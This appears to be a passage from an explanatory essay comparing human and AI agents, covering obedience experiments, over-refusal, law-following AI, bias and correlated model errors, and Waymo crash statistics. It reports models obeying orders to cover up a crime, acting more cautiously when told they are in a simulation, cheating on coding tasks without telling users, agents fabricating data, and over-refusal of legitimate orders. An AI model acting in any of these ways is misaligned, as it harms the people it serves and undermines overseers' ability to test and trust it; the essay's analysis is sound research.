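Like Milgram's more sceptical participants, a model that believes the scenario is fictional does nothing wrong by playing along. To check for this, Rivasseau asked the four models that had refused whether they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was every time, and GPT-5.2 said so in seven of ten runs, though the question itself may have suggested a test. He didn't ask the 12 models that obeyed, so the check can't show whether they thought the employee was imaginary.

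A model that suspects it is being tested might obey more freely because the scenario looks like a story, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching. The Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the second possibility. GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot in a simulation and came across a man attacking a warehouse worker. It shot him in seven of ten runs, but in only one of ten when the instructions said it was in a simulation. Nobody had ordered it to shoot, so the experiment measured restraint rather than obedience. Still, if suspicion has the same effect when models get wrongful orders, laboratory tests will make them look safer than they are.

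The objection is weakest against Köbis and colleagues, because the die game has no dying employee to make a model suspicious. But the game's stakes are low, and a model could treat the order to report ten sixes as part of the game. Compliance was lower in the tax task, which involves a well-known legal duty.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared how often models said they would take a dishonest shortcut with how often they cheated on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The two were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.30, which could easily be due to chance), though the two measures used different tasks and the comparison covered few models. The models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of 264 cases of cheating, so a user often wouldn't know anything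 was wrong.

### Teaching models to refuse

If developers can train models to refuse wrongful orders, they can fix high compliance. Rivasseau's results for four companies suggest that some have made progress.

| Developer | Earlier model: times it obeyed | Later model: times it obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 10 of 10 | GPT-5.2: 0 of 10 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 10 of 10 | Grok 4: 5 of 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 10 of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 of 10 |
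| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0 of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0 of 10 |

Models clearly don't improve automatically. Rivasseau also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably trained their models on similar scenarios, since he based his own on a published Anthropic test. A model that has learned to refuse in such scenarios might still help with a fraud that looks like ordinary bookkeeping.

Training can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model declines legitimate orders. Ben-Zion told Calcalist that AI companies have to balance safety against usability, because people won't use a model that refuses every request. In Pochampally's test, models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most human judges would have gone ahead. In the Milgram-like test, MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused the first or second of the 12 shocks. Refusing that early protects the learner, but a principal might reasonably object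 that a mild shock to a willing volunteer is acceptable.

The obedience tests provide little evidence about whether making models refuse wrongful orders also makes them worse at carrying out legitimate ones. Rivasseau gave his models only the criminal order, so his results don't show whether the models that refused it would also refuse legitimate orders. Köbis and colleagues included honest orders, and in the tax task models followed 94% of them, compared with 90% for people. But their guardrail results cover only orders to cheat fully, so we can't tell whether the warnings also disrupted honest work.

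A guardrail can do more harm than good if it also blocks legitimate orders, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is wrongful. A guardrail raises the share of wrongful orders that a model refuses from 5% to 95%, but also makes it refuse 1% of legitimate orders. For every 1,000 orders, the guardrail stops 0.9 more wrongful ones and blocks about ten legitimate ones. It is worth having only if obeying a wrongful order does more than about 11 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Helping to hide a violent crime easily does that much harm, but breaking a rule about stationery purchases doesn't. False alarms would do less harm if the model asked for confirmation instead of refusing.

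### Refusal as a restraint on power

Whether AI systems refuse orders also matters for politics, because powerful people depend on others to carry out their plans. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to alter the count and technicians to take broadcasters off the air. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. This need for willing people limits leaders even where courts and parliaments are weak. If AI agents could do these jobs and obeyed every order, a small group could seize power with far less human help, even if the AI systems had no ambitions of their own.

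The figures from the die game illustrate how much this restraint could weaken. If an order needs five people, and each would comply 40% of the time regardless of what the others do, all five would comply only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Five AI agents that each independently comply 95% of the time would all comply about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the agents were copies of one model and received the same order, they would tend to make the same choice, so all five would comply closer to 95% of the time.

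Real leaders face less resistance than this calculation implies, because they can choose their followers. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, principals could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose fully dishonest machines than fully dishonest people. Human refusal isn't always good, since an official can obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose.

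One answer is to build AI agents that refuse unlawful orders no matter who gives them, an approach called *law-following AI*. If this worked, replacing people with AI could make a coup harder, because every copy of the agent would refuse and a general couldn't win the copies over with bribes or threats against family. The four models tested by Rivasseau that refused the order in all 40 of their runs show that current systems can refuse at least when the crime is obvious.

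Less obvious crimes are harder for an agent to recognize. It can only apply the law to the facts it has, and a principal can leave some out, as the trials with fainter evidence showed. A soldier can see that a crowd is unarmed, but an AI agent may have only the general's description. The law can also be unclear, and an agent that refuses whenever a lawyer might object would delay a lot of ordinary business.

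Law-following AI offers even less protection if whoever gives the orders also controls the law or the agent. A ruler who has captured the legislature can make the order lawful first. Someone with enough technical skill can retrain the model, or replace it with an open-weight one that was never trained to refuse. In the test by Pihlakas and Dagohoy, the three most obedient models gave the final shock in 70% of their runs under the conditions closest to Milgram's. Anyone can download those models. A government that wants its AI agents to restrain its leaders would also have to stop those leaders from choosing or altering the agents on their own.

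## Where do human and machine biases come from, and which errors are shared?

People who do the same job often give very different answers to the same question, and their managers rarely realise how different. Copies of one AI model differ much less, but they share the same faults, and models from competing companies also make many of the same mistakes. A principal comparing a team of people with a group of AI agents therefore needs to know whether the members of each tend to make the same errors at the same time.

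### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a manager asks a clerk to estimate how long four deliveries will take. Each takes 100 minutes, but the clerk guessed 99, 103, 103 and 107. The average guess is 103, so the clerk's bias is 3 minutes. The guesses differ from that average by −4, 0, 0 and 4 minutes. The average of the squares of these differences is 8. This is the *variance*, a measure of noise.

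Statisticians often measure total error by squaring each miss and averaging the squares. The clerk missed by −1, 3, 3 and 7 minutes, so the *mean squared error* is (1 + 9 + 9 + 49) / 4 = 17. That equals the square of the bias plus the variance (9 + 8), as it always does:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each miss is the bias plus that guess's deviation from the average guess. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice the product of the two. The products cancel out over all the guesses, because deviations from an average add up to zero.

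Agents with the same total error can need different remedies. If the right answer is 100, a program that always guesses 104 has a bias of 4, no noise and a mean squared error of 16. A clerk who is right on average, but whose guesses have a variance of 16, has the same mean squared error. A manager can fix the program by subtracting 4 from every guess. Subtracting a constant wouldn't help with the clerk, but averaging the guesses of four such clerks would cut the variance to 4, if they guess independently.

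Squared error suits quantities such as times and prices. Counting errors is better for mistakes such as paying the wrong supplier, but the distinction between bias and noise still applies. Clerks share a bias if they all pay the same out-of-date account, but their errors are noise if each picks a different wrong account.

### How much professionals disagree

An organisation can measure noise with a *noise audit*, in which several people who do the same job judge the same cases separately. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because if two people price the same insurance policy differently, at least one of them is wrong. The book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made such audits widely known.

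strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that in an audit at an insurance company, the median difference between two underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55%, and the median difference between two claims adjusters' payouts was 43%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives the example of quotes for $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their average. Kahneman describes the cases as routine in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Yet when Kahneman and his two co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%.

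Criminal sentences vary about as much. In a study summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. If that is the average gap and the sentences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.1 years. Bias would add as much to the total error as noise does only if the average sentence were about three years too long or too short.

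Some judges are harsher than others with every defendant. But in many systems, the book attributes more of the noise to *pattern noise*, which Econlib's review describes as differences in how particular judges treat particular kinds of defendant. Asking the harshest judges to be more lenient wouldn't remove it. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people also disagree with themselves when they see the same problem twice.

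An insurer that replaced 20 underwriters with copies of one model would remove the differences between underwriters. The model could still price the same policy differently on different runs, and any bias it had would affect every policy. The gain in consistency would also be smaller for precise orders, which leave people less room to disagree. For example, pilots repeating back an altitude seldom get it wrong.

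### What leads people astray

People partly hear and see what they expect, like the pilot who expected runway 16 right and read back "16 right" instead of "16 left". Expectations can also distort a series of decisions. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites an analysis of asylum cases, which found that applicants were less likely to succeed if the previous applicant had succeeded. Officials may have felt that a run of approvals was due to end.

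Fatigue makes people check less and rely more on habit. Its effect is hard to measure in real work because cases rarely come in random order. If a court hears its weakest applications last, judges will look harsher in the afternoon even if they aren't tired. Overload also strains attention but is easier to measure, as the pilots' errors on long messages showed.

Junior staff defer to rank because they assume a superior knows more, or because they dread an argument. A superior's presence adds to the pressure. Milgram's participants obeyed much less often when the experimenter gave his orders by phone.

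Self-interest usually biases people's errors in their own favour. For example, few people accidentally overpay their taxes year after year. The bias is stronger when people can easily avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. In the die game, people cheated far more when they could set a dial towards profit and have a program make the false reports, although the rewards were the same.

Sympathy leads an agent to apply the same rule differently to different people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites evidence that more attractive defendants have received more lenient treatment, and that judges favour members of their own ethnic group. An experiment with federal judges, described below, found a large effect.

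Across an organisation, self-interest and deference mostly produce bias, because they push most people in the same direction. Fatigue and sympathy vary with the hour and the case, so much of their effect is noise. But if most of the staff sympathise with the same group, their decisions will be biased against everyone else.

### What leads models astray

An LLM learns to predict the text in its training data, so it can pick up the data's prejudices and gaps along with its facts. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with a range of political views and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants from the opposite background and more lenient with those from their own. The models were playing assigned characters, so they may have been acting out what they had learned about prejudiced jurors. Still, a company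 that gives its AI agent a personality might also give it that character's prejudices.

Developers then train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. That would explain why the reasoning models Meincke and colleagues tested complied more often under social pressure, but the models could also have learned to give in from the human conversations in their training data.

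Models can also respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing, because the words themselves are the input. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate on reworded requests by its rate on the original ones. An agent that completes 80% of tasks as originally worded, but only 72% when requests are reworded (for example, from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan"), scores 0.9. Superficial changes to other inputs matter too. For example, a different-looking screen made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable.

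When an order leaves out a detail, a model often fills the gap with a typical value, because complete instructions are common in its training data. This may be why the models in Tzanis and Klontzas's tests so often invented missing details. A typical value suits most users but is wrong for anyone with an unusual case. Copies of a model will tend to choose the same value, so a gap in a standard form could lead to thousands of identical errors.

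### One case for judges and models

In a series of experiments, researchers gave judges and AI models the same case, which allows a direct comparison of how closely people and models follow rules.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave about 30 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's character.

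Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't, much as with law students who had taken part in the same experiment. They then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the paper that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

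The follow-up used a car accident case in which the judge had to work out which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann had already tested 61 federal judges on it in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). They varied where the accident happened, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the court hearing the case had a fairly strict rule or a flexible standard. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that AI models applied the law consistently and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong (reported in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

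| Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 judges, war crimes appeal | None detected | Large |
| GPT-4o, war crimes appeal | Strong | None found |
| 61 judges, car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| AI models, car accident | They followed it every time | None, since they always followed the law |

Klerman and Spamann report that the judges who decided the car accident case didn't favour the sympathetic side, so the claim that sympathy sways judges but not models rests on a single case and about 30 judges. The evidence that models apply a stated rule more consistently than judges do is stronger, because it comes from both experiments.

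The models did better for anyone who wants orders carried out as written. They treated like cases alike, and litigants could predict the result. But a rule's author can't foresee every case, and an experienced judge may know when following the rule would be unjust. Posner, who leans towards this view, pointed out that law students are also rigid about rules and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

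The experiments can't show whether the judges who responded to sympathetic facts were wise or merely prejudiced, because the researchers chose facts that were legally irrelevant and the judges' written reasons don't mention the defendant's character. Experienced judges can also be rigid. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann say that judges who should have used the flexible standard tended to follow the older, stricter rule.

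A better test would use cases where the rule's author would clearly want an exception. For example, a manager tells a clerk to reject every expense claim filed after 30 days, and one employee files late because she was in a coma. The manager would almost certainly want that claim paid, so a model that rejects it has made a mistake even though it followed the rule. A clerk who accepts late claims from friends, however, is showing favouritism. A principal could give both cases to a person and a model before deciding which should handle claims.

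Posner attributes the models' strictness to learning from the law's "official story", the formal reasons that judges publish. The 2016 judges wrote about precedent after apparently deciding on other grounds, and a model trained on such opinions would give precedent the most weight. The summary drafted by Claude goes further and says this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Wu's results make that doubtful, since models asked to play jurors did respond to a defendant's background.

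### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

If an organisation sends the same order to 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten will make an error, give or take three (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1). If it instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that all share a fault affecting 1% of orders, the average is still ten errors per order, but all 1,000 copies fail on 1% of orders and none fail on the rest.

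Most real agents fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide, the variance of the number of errors among n agents with error rate p is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

| Correlation (ρ) | Average errors among 1,000 agents | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
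| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the spread, because 1,000 agents form almost half a million pairs.

Shared faults are easy to miss in a trial. Over 50 different orders, the clerks would make about 500 errors between them, but the copies would have a 60% chance of making none (0.99⁵⁰). If they made none, the manager might well conclude that they were perfect.

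Copies of an AI system fail together only if something triggers the same fault in all of them. If each copy handles a different customer, and the fault appears only with unusual surnames, the errors will be scattered, much like those of human clerks. A new tax form that reaches every copy on the same morning is more dangerous because it could trigger the fault in all of them at once. But one correction can fix every copy, while a manager may have to retrain clerks one at a time.

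Clerks aren't fully independent either, since they share manuals, training and managers. Engineers found a similar problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the teams had read ambiguous instructions the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* and ask whether programs written by different LLMs fail more independently.

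### Different companies, the same mistakes

Researchers tested code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. Two programs that each failed 10 of 100 tests at random would share one failure on average. The real programs shared far more failures than chance would predict, and even when they failed different tests, the underlying fault was often the same. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When the programs came from a single model, the corresponding figure was less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

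Different models also often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had a similar design. More accurate models also did so more often, even when their companies and designs were different.

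Part of this agreement may come from the tests. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would often agree on them too. And where the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models agreed more than chance would produce on ten sets of questions, even after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how alike two models' writing was by how much smaller their texts became when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the least alike scored 0.086. A principal who wants a second opinion from another model should therefore pick one that writes very differently, though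 this reduces shared errors without removing them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events. It suggests that shared training data, RLHF and similar designs may be responsible. However, forecasts of yes-or-no events tend to have correlated errors even when the forecasters have nothing in common. If an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low chance is wrong in the same direction. Without human forecasts of the same events, we can't tell how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

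Shared errors limit what a principal can gain by consulting several models. Averaging their answers reduces noise but leaves any shared bias. If 100 clerks all had the first clerk's bias of 3 and variance of 8, the mean squared error of their average guess would be 9.08 (9 + 8/100), barely above the 9 that comes from bias alone.

Shared errors can also make majority voting less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote weighted all models equally, regardless of accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

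Shared judgements can also lead many organisations to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected. But a good candidate whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to rank them higher.

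A principal might instead ask a person to check whenever models disagree. That would catch some errors but miss those on which the models agree. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous.

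## Is it enough for a machine to make fewer errors than people?

Anyone who rejects a machine because it makes errors has to give the job to a person, who will make errors too. A lower error rate is therefore a good reason to prefer the machine, if both were tested fairly and their errors do similar harm. Two separate analyses found that Waymo's driverless taxis had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. There are no comparable figures for war, and some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it made fewer errors than soldiers.

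### The comparative argument

Suppose a hospital's nurses make 40 serious dosing errors a year and a dispensing machine would make 30. If the hospital waits for a machine that makes none, its patients suffer ten extra serious errors each year. On this argument, a machine only has to make fewer errors than the people it would replace.

The totals don't show who gets hurt. The nurses' errors might be spread across all the wards, while the machine's 30 all affect children because it misreads low body weights. Those children's parents would have good reason to object, even though the hospital as a whole had become safer. The machine's errors might also all happen on the same morning, because copies of one system share the same faults.

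The alternative to the machine can also improve. If barcode scanners would cut the nurses' errors from 40 to 15, the hospital should buy scanners instead of the machine. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this argument about cars. It calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard and cites a transport researcher's estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A city should therefore compare robotaxis with buses as well as with human drivers.

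Another objection is about how companies gather their evidence. *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the view that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Patients in a trial have also agreed to take part, whereas a pedestrian hasn't agreed to share the road with a test vehicle. Schneier finds both the drug-trial view and the comparative argument compelling. They are compatible if we use the comparative argument to judge which system is better in the long run and the rules for trials to determine how a company may find out.

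### A fair test for both sides

Kevin Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers often call AI models' performance "superhuman" based on tests of people that are too weak or too poorly documented to support the claim. They proposed a checklist for running and reporting such tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, similarly requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

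Such details can determine the result. The judges had 55 minutes to read the war crimes case, and with a week their decisions might have been closer to GPT-4o's or further from them. Stakes matter too, and the people in the die game risked only a few cents by refusing to lie.

The people in the test should also resemble those who would otherwise do the work. An insurer that plans to hand simple claims to an AI agent should compare it with the junior clerks who handle them now. The firm's best adjuster would set the bar too high, and students recruited online would probably set it too low.

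In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to a realistic comparison of people and AI agents. They chose 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's web page, and hired three qualified freelancers for each. The freelancers could use any software they liked, and they used AI tools in about a quarter of their activities. Four AI agents attempted the same tasks. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. One agent couldn't read a file it had been given, so it looked for a different one.

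Wang and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date, so the gap in quality may have narrowed or closed. Their method is still useful because the human workers could use AI, and for many office jobs the real alternative to an AI agent is now a person with an AI assistant.

A fair comparison also needs the same unit for people and machines. Waymo, the robotaxi company, gives an example from US statistics for 2022, when police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Each robotaxi in a crash counts as one crashed vehicle, so comparing robotaxis with the figure of 1.9 makes them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

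### How much evidence a rare failure needs

An agent that carries out 300 orders without an error may still make errors. Suppose its chance of failing is p on each order, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n orders without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

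p ≈ 3/n

After 300 orders without an error, the principal can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, according to the *rule of three*.

In Cardosi's studies, about one radio message in 1,200 ended in an uncorrected readback error. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent does at least as well, a principal would need about 3,600 orders in a row without an error. Even an agent that erred half as often as the pilots and controllers would probably fail this test, because it would make 1.5 errors on average in 3,600 orders and have only a 22% chance of making none (e^−1.5). If errors do occur, the upper bound on the agent's error rate over n orders rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two.

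The rule assumes that the orders are independent and resemble those the agent will get at work. Giving an agent the same order 3,600 times shows little beyond how it handles that order. It is also unclear how far the old record still applies to a new version of the model.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Road crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A calculation in the discussion of Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* rounds the distance to 300 million miles and estimates that Waymo would take about 20 years to cover it at 50,000 trips a week. Waymo expanded much faster than this estimate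 assumed and had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driving is the best-measured case because US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo publishes its mileage. The most thorough independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. The paper was still a preprint in July 2026.

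Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles, and human drivers covered 222 billion. Teoh and colleagues had to decide which of Waymo's crashes to count, because a company must report even a light scrape while people call the police only for more serious crashes. Three researchers read Waymo's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors or company name. They counted the crash if at least two of them thought so.

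The answer depends heavily on how Waymo's crashes are counted. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The table compares that rate with Waymo's under three counting methods, using Teoh and colleagues' published numbers.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those that a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
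| Only those that a reasonable person would report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because people fail to report more than half of their crashes, so their true rate is probably above 8 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, which gives Waymo no benefit from the doubtful cases. The 95% interval for that row is 60% to 75% fewer crashes.

For crashes that injured someone, the reduction was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo's cars also rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than people did, though that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. Because other people's errors caused most of these crashes, the crash rate does not measure how often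 Waymo's cars make errors.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher than theirs in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo researchers described their method for comparing the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its counts imply about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the reduction could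 be between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, a similar calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

These intervals cover only chance. They don't allow for errors in the human benchmark, which may matter more.

### Which drivers, and which crashes?

The two analyses agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes but not on the rates behind it.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
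|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| People | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| People, San Francisco only | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Waymo counts any reported injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out some crashes in which someone complained of pain but walked away. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable, but they matter a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. The rest must come from the weighting, the years covered and the city boundaries each team used.

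Applying that correction to Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco figure would raise it to 1.87. Waymo's rate of 0.67 there would then be 64% lower than people's, instead of the 90% Waymo reports. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is much less certain than its direction.

Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' sample. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the serious driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap.

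This reduces Waymo's advantage but doesn't erase it. If the empty cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the 81% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for their own journey should make this adjustment. A city counting its injured residents should use the unadjusted figure, but it should also account for the extra traffic that empty cars create.

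A less obvious weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had an LLM classify the crashes from these descriptions, then checked the results against other data in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the LLM classified only seven that way. The descriptions also often left out facts recorded elsewhere in the report. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. They used other data to identify crashes in which an airbag went off, but they may have wrongly excluded other crashes because the descriptions understated the damage.

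Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to measure how its cars change current safety, and those drivers are part of current traffic. It adds that nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo either with all drivers or with sober ones. The average driver is the wrong baseline for a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver, but Waymo says that no public data exist for a better one.

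Crash statistics leave out other harms, such as an ambulance delayed by a stationary robotaxi. Streetsblog lists Waymo cars that stopped in bicycle lanes, drove past school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. Quartz (2026) notes that the record also covers only one company, on roads it has mapped in advance. Few of its competitors publish their mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave the industry with no common way to compare companies.

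Deaths remain the hardest outcome to compare. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so cars with the same fatal crash rate would have had a 33% chance of having none over Waymo's distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still have been as high as 2.7 times the human rate. The company has now driven far enough for a better test, but its published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

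These figures are nonetheless strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do in the areas where Waymo operates. Two teams using different benchmarks found a large reduction, and none of the criticisms seems big enough to reverse it. A hospital or bank making a similar claim about an AI agent would need its own equivalents of miles driven and crash reports, as well as an outside auditor.

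### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, doesn't expect armed robots to obey the laws of war perfectly, but he thinks they could eventually obey them better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed that a person is armed. It wouldn't shoot out of fear or to avenge dead friends. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin proposed software he called an *ethical governor*, which would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

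Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of the mental health of troops in Iraq. Some soldiers and marines admitted hitting civilians or destroying property unnecessarily, and many would not say that they would report a comrade who had killed an innocent person. These answers undermine the assumption that a human soldier is a safe default. But the survey relied on what troops said about themselves, so it does not show how often they broke the law per patrol or per shot fired. There was also no robot record to compare with the soldiers' answers, because Arkin's robot was only a proposal.

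Measuring that record would be much harder than measuring crashes. War has no standard unit like the mile driven for comparing error rates, and the two sides often dispute whether someone who was killed was a fighter. To show that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions, its makers would need about 3,000 realistic test decisions without such an error. The enemy would also adapt. Fighters who learned that a weapon did not attack people carrying white flags would start carrying them, and the earlier test results would no longer apply.

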